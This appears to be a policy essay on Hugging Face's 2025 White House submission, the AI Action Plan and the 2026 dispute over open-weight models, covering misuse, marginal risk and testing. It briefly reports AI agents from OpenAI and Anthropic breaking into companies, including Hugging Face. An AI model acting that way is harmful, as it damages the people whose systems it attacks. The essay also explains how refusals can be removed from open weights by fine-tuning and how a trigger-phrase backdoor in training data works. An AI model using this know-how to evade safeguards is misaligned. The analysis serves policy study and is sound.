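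Besides warning about publishers' deals with closed developers, Hugging Face said that good data could now cost as much as the computation for training a leading model, or more, but gave no example. It proposed tax incentives, open datasets and specialised trusts to manage sensitive data in fields such as health care and climate science. It named two projects as models for public support, a data catalogue from the AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM helped to found, and an effort to digitise public collections at the Boston Public Library.

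Cheaper licences alone would not solve this problem for fully open developers. They publish their training data, and a publisher that sells access to its archive is unlikely to let a customer give the text away. Public-domain books and government records avoid this, but they can't replace recent journalism or technical writing. Hugging Face's proposals would therefore help open developers but would not give them everything closed developers can buy.

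In the European study, Blind and colleagues also found that policies to promote open source within the public sector had often failed. Laws requiring agencies to develop and reuse open-source software generally failed as well, often because nobody gave the agencies practical guidance.

### The submission and the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) supports open models for reasons similar to Hugging Face's. It says many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to a closed developer, and researchers often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It doesn't mention the multiplier or the GDP estimates.

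The table compares the plan with Hugging Face's requests, some of which it combines.

| Hugging Face's request | The AI Action Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and expand NAIRR | Expands the pilot and prepares a lasting operation | Adopted |
| Reserve public computing for open-source projects | Tries to make computing easier for start-ups and academics to rent, with no reserved share | Partly adopted |
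| Open data, with tax incentives | Supports scientific datasets and access to federal data, with no tax incentives | Partly adopted |
| Help organisations develop AI for their own needs | Promotes open models to small and medium-sized businesses | Partly adopted |
| Expand NIST's role in bringing experts together | Gives NIST several such tasks | Adopted |
| Fund research into efficient models | No such programme | Absent |
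| Set efficiency standards and favour the most efficient adequate tool | Neither | Absent |
| Share AI expertise between agencies | Strengthens a council of agencies' AI officers | Adopted |
| Train agencies to evaluate AI | Provides guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | Adopted |
| Make evaluations representative and open, with industry partners | Supports evaluation research and partnerships, with no preference for open tests | Partly adopted |
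| Document AI systems where security is at stake | No general requirement | Absent |
| Build purpose-specific systems for government | Lets agencies customise the models they buy | Partly adopted |
| Extend cybersecurity practice to AI | Promotes secure design and sharing of information on threats | Adopted |

The plan relies mainly on markets to improve access to computing. Companies that want a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with cloud providers, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. The plan proposes spot and forward markets, like those for other commodities, so that people could buy computing for immediate use or fix a price in advance. Hugging Face had not suggested this. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* argues that the country also needs to invest in organisations that release strong open models without a conflicting business interest,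 which better access to computing would not create by itself.

The plan also describes the decision to release a model openly as "fundamentally up to the developer", a position Hugging Face had not asked the government to take. But it went against the company's wishes by directing NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Hugging Face had praised the framework and cited its attention to the use of resources.

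None of these matches proves that Hugging Face influenced the plan. The AI Alliance also told the White House that open-source AI was good for the economy and asked it to formally establish NAIRR. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for AI, and its partners put open innovation first among their four recommendations, and the Open Source Initiative also argued for openness. NAIRR was already running as a pilot, so expanding it was an obvious proposal. Hugging Face has built much of its case on small models, and its most characteristic requests were about efficiency. The plan adopted none of those, so the administration was more likely responding to a widely shared view than to this company in particular.

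### What happened by December 2026

Most of the later measures focus on the use of American open models more than on funding their development. In 2025, the National Science Foundation invited proposals for a centre to run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) beyond its pilot. The CREATE AI Act, a bill introduced that year, would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law.

The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill directing NIST to write voluntary guidelines on preparing federal datasets for AI training. The guidelines could make government data much more useful to open developers, but they would not reward private organisations for sharing data or reduce the price of publishers' archives. The committee also approved a bill to put NIST's centre for AI standards into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That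 could give the plan's work on evaluation a firmer basis.

In August, OSTP published a national security strategy for science and technology that names 15 critical areas, including AI and autonomy, which has 12 subfields. But Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the 24-page document doesn't mention open weights or open-source software. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the list covers technologies and openness is a way of releasing them. OSTP also says its lists are not comprehensive, and it still had to produce a separate AI plan.

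Congress came closer to Hugging Face's position two weeks later. On 1 September, a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). The bill directs the Department of Commerce to support the adoption of American open models, partly by identifying obstacles. It would also publicise the risks of Chinese models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

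Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, among the users. The committees concluded that low cost, customisation and performance close to the best closed models were driving adoption. Hugging Face had given almost the same reasons in 2025. It had also expected American leadership in open models to strengthen the country. But the committees found no American open-weight model competitive at the price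 and performance customers wanted, and they recommended building one. Removing barriers to adoption, as the September bill proposes, will achieve little until such a model exists. Somebody has to pay for training it, and the plan only partly promised the public investment that Hugging Face asked for.

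## Security, misuse and the dispute over open release

Hugging Face's third argument is that open models make American AI more secure. This is convincing for a hospital, bank or government agency that uses such models. But it leaves out the people who could be harmed by someone else's misuse of a model, and the case against releasing powerful models centres on them. By July 2026 Hugging Face had publicly acknowledged this risk, and even the best-known critic of open release was asking for tests rather than a ban.

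### How openness protects the user

Hugging Face compares a model's documentation to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, an organisation with such lists can look up which of its programs contain it and replace the component. With similar records for AI, a hospital could learn that its model was derived from one with a known fault, or trained on a dataset that someone had tampered with.

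The comparison works for a model's origins but less well for its behaviour. Engineers can often identify a vulnerable software component from its version number alone, but nobody can tell from a list of datasets how a model will respond to a hostile prompt. The documentation is therefore only useful alongside testing.

Security certification could include inspecting a fully open model's training data. Suppose an attacker plants documents in that data that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. With only the weights, an inspector must look for the phrase by trial and error and may never find it, but access to the training data also lets them search for suspicious documents. However, Hugging Face names no certification that has worked this way. Training sets are also enormous, and inspectors can search only for problems they can describe.

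The last step is to run open weights on machines cut off from the internet, so that no prompts or patient records leave the building. Hugging Face adds that the weights should be in "secure formats". Some model files can carry hidden commands that run when a user loads them, whereas a secure format holds only the weights and their labels. Isolation can't stop a sabotaged model from giving bad answers, so the isolated machine still needs the documentation and inspection.

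### The risk to everyone else

A criminal who runs an open model on a private computer gets the same protection as the hospital. Nobody else can see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

The developer of a closed model can limit misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs that check prompts and answers, and finding and closing suspicious accounts. If it discovers a new danger after release, it can change the model for everyone. When the weights are open, only the trained refusals come with the copy on a user's machine, and the user can remove them by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

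Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman do not discuss malicious use, China or DeepSeek in the submission, even though OlympicCoder learned from DeepSeek's R1. Omitting misuse is awkward for their first line of argument, because an open model that fully matched a closed one would also match its dangerous abilities. Eight days before Hugging Face sent its comments, Anthropic (2025) had told the same White House office that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. The same concern would apply to an open model that equalled Claude at everything, though not to OlympicCoder, which beat Claude only at contest programming.

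In Hugging Face's defence, the White House had asked for policy priorities, not a full account of risks. The company had also addressed the subject in 2024, when it welcomed a study of powerful open-weight models in a response to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (Hugging Face, 2024). According to its own list of policy papers, it responded that September to NIST's draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). But those responses went to other agencies under the previous administration, and the 2025 submission itself does not argue that the benefits of open release outweigh the danger to outsiders.

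### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release usually want governments to judge it by its marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For a specific threat, an analyst estimates how much harm people can do with search engines, closed models and earlier open models, then how much they could do if they also had the new model, allowing for any defences. The difference is the marginal risk, which the analyst weighs against the benefits of release.

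Suppose criminals break into 100 small companies a month with existing tools, and would break into 110 with the help of a new open model. The model's marginal risk is the 10 additional break-ins a month. If an equally capable open model is already available, the marginal risk is close to zero.

The US government took this approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). As Jung (2024) points out in *Comments of TechFreedom*, the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence on marginal risk to decide on restrictions. The AI Alliance then asked NIST to apply the same standard in its guidance on misuse.

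The method rightly stops people from blaming a new model for harm that would have happened anyway, but it can make a series of releases look safer than it is. If seven models in a row each raise the number of break-ins by only 10%, the total goes from 100 to about 195. The baseline also matters, because a model may add little to what people can do with other open models but a lot to what they can do with closed models that have working safeguards.

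Timing is a harder problem because much of the best evidence about a model's dangers comes from watching people use it, and by then nobody can withdraw the weights. A government that waits for proof can restrict only later models. For a threat such as an engineered pandemic, there are also no past cases to count. A government can therefore use marginal risk to decide what to measure, but not to decide how much uncertainty to accept or whether the developer or the critic should have to prove the case. Most of the later dispute is about those two questions.

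### What others told the White House in 2025

Three other responses to the same request dealt directly with subjects that Hugging Face left out.

In its response, signed by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), OpenAI treated DeepSeek mainly as a national threat. It compared the company to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and argued against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models, mainly because the Chinese government could compel the company to manipulate them and could demand users' data. Hugging Face's security argument answers the concern about data well, because a copy of R1 on a disconnected machine sends no data to China. It only partly answers the concern about manipulation, since DeepSeek did not publish the training data an inspector would need.

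OpenAI called the choice between open and closed AI "a false choice" and wanted open models to be readily available in friendly countries. Lehane did not ask for limits on American open models. OpenAI proposed a purely voluntary testing partnership with the federal government, which would include checking foreign models for back doors. Participating companies would get relief from state laws on the security of advanced models.

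Anthropic was more concerned about misuse. In its tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording showed clearly malicious intent. Anthropic said that R1 was not yet capable enough to be a direct threat to national security, but that a later model on the open internet might be. It asked the government to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It thought developers should have to test their systems if evidence emerged that AI posed critical national security risks. Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights", but did not say whether these could include weights that a developer wanted to publish.

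The AI Alliance, by contrast, opposed export controls on open models, arguing that they would hurt American companies without preventing rival countries from developing their own AI. It also asked the administration to direct agencies not to prefer proprietary models. But it urged the government to keep enough expertise to work with industry on evaluations and national security threats. Hugging Face made a similar request for evaluation partnerships but did not say which threats the partners should look for.

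Restricting only American developers would do little to reduce the risk Anthropic described. Chinese companies would continue to release models, and more of the world would probably build on them. As of December 2026, the best open-weight model is Chinese, so an American limit would mostly hold back models less capable than one anybody can already download.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

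The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers, and OSTP director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

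On 24 July, Hugging Face and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Much of it repeats what Hugging Face said in 2025 about cost, competition and control. It also calls for more computing power for researchers and start-ups and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

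Unlike the submission, the letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still reject a ban. They argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses, and that open models give many more people access to such tools. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

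The signatories also defend distillation as a normal way to improve and test models. They distinguish it from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, which they would address through targeted laws and contracts. Hugging Face had a direct interest here, because a broad restriction on distillation could have covered projects like OlympicCoder.

Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI and Anthropic on the same side. In that article, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, and other critics accuse closed developers of inviting rules that would protect them from competition. The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a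 model, and two months later it agreed to buy Hugging Face.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the reply, published by Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, and he argues that this danger is the same whether or not that government publishes its weights. His secondary fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he says open weights may well be riskier. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

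Amodei proposes tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The testing proposal goes further than Anthropic's 2025 submission, which made mandatory testing depend on evidence of critical risks.

The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested, since both oppose a general ban and want targeted measures against improper distillation. They differ on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories' case is reasonable for software, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. Amodei's main counterexample is biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in a well-run emergency programme. The letter doesn't discuss biology, and it relies on experience with open-source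 software, which offers little guidance there.

They also differ on when to act. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but released weights can't be recalled. Testing before release fits the problem better, but it would be harder on open developers than Amodei's phrase "open and closed" suggests. If a closed model gives dangerous advice about viruses, its developer can block those requests and still release the model. The developer of an open model has to assume that some users will remove the block, so it must remove the ability from the model or keep the weights private. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. Anthropic thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China has its own interest in preventing them.

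Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in September 2026 that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient. Those laws apply to a criminal who uses an open model to break into a network, but they mostly work after the damage is done, and only if the police can identify and reach the attacker. They also don't cover biological misuse.

### A testing framework that exempts open models

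The Trump administration chose a much narrower form of testing than Amodei wanted. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on catastrophic AI risks. It lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In early August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models.

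Three people familiar with the White House's framework for testing AI models told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that it would not apply to open-weight models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The framework asks developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Xinhua adds that exempt models might have to undergo review later if their abilities improved sharply, and that companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art. The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the details are hard to confirm.

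The exemption fits the AI Action Plan's support for open models. There is also a practical case for it, because the best American open-weight models are well behind the leading closed ones, and testing the leaders first puts scarce expert time where new dangers are likely to appear. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework came only weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models were responsible for such intrusions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems in 2026. These incidents support the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe.

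The OpenAI and Anthropic cases don't show that open models need less testing. The two companies could change or shut down the models involved, which nobody could do with a model that thousands of people had downloaded. Mistakes about open models are therefore harder to correct, which is a reason to test models with dangerous abilities before releasing them openly. A threshold based on ability alone would exempt most open developers and still cover the few models that are dangerous.

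### The lag in hacking ability and an attempt to widen it

How long the exemption remains reasonable depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) supports the upper part of that range. Both estimates are longer than the three months Raschka found for the best open-weight model across a wider range of tests, although Epoch made its estimate before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

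A lag of about six months gives governments some warning. If a closed model shows a new ability to break into networks, officials can expect a downloadable model to have it about six months later, and software companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in the meantime. That is enough time to update a web browser, but much too short for a hospital or water company to replace old equipment that no longer receives updates.

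Developers could try to lengthen the lag by keeping dangerous material out of training. This is meant to prevent the model from acquiring the ability, whereas a trained refusal leaves the ability in place. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

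The filter doubled the number of test tasks the model failed, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw can often work out how to exploit it, and a developer can't remove that understanding without making the model worse at its main job.

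Filtering may work better in biology, where the most dangerous knowledge is more specialised and overlaps less with what most users need. Anthropic also says its research with the company AE Studio on training models in modules might make open weights safer. Neither method can stop a skilled user from collecting the missing material and training the model on it after release. That takes more effort and expertise than removing a model's refusals, so filtering is likely to deter amateurs more than a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.
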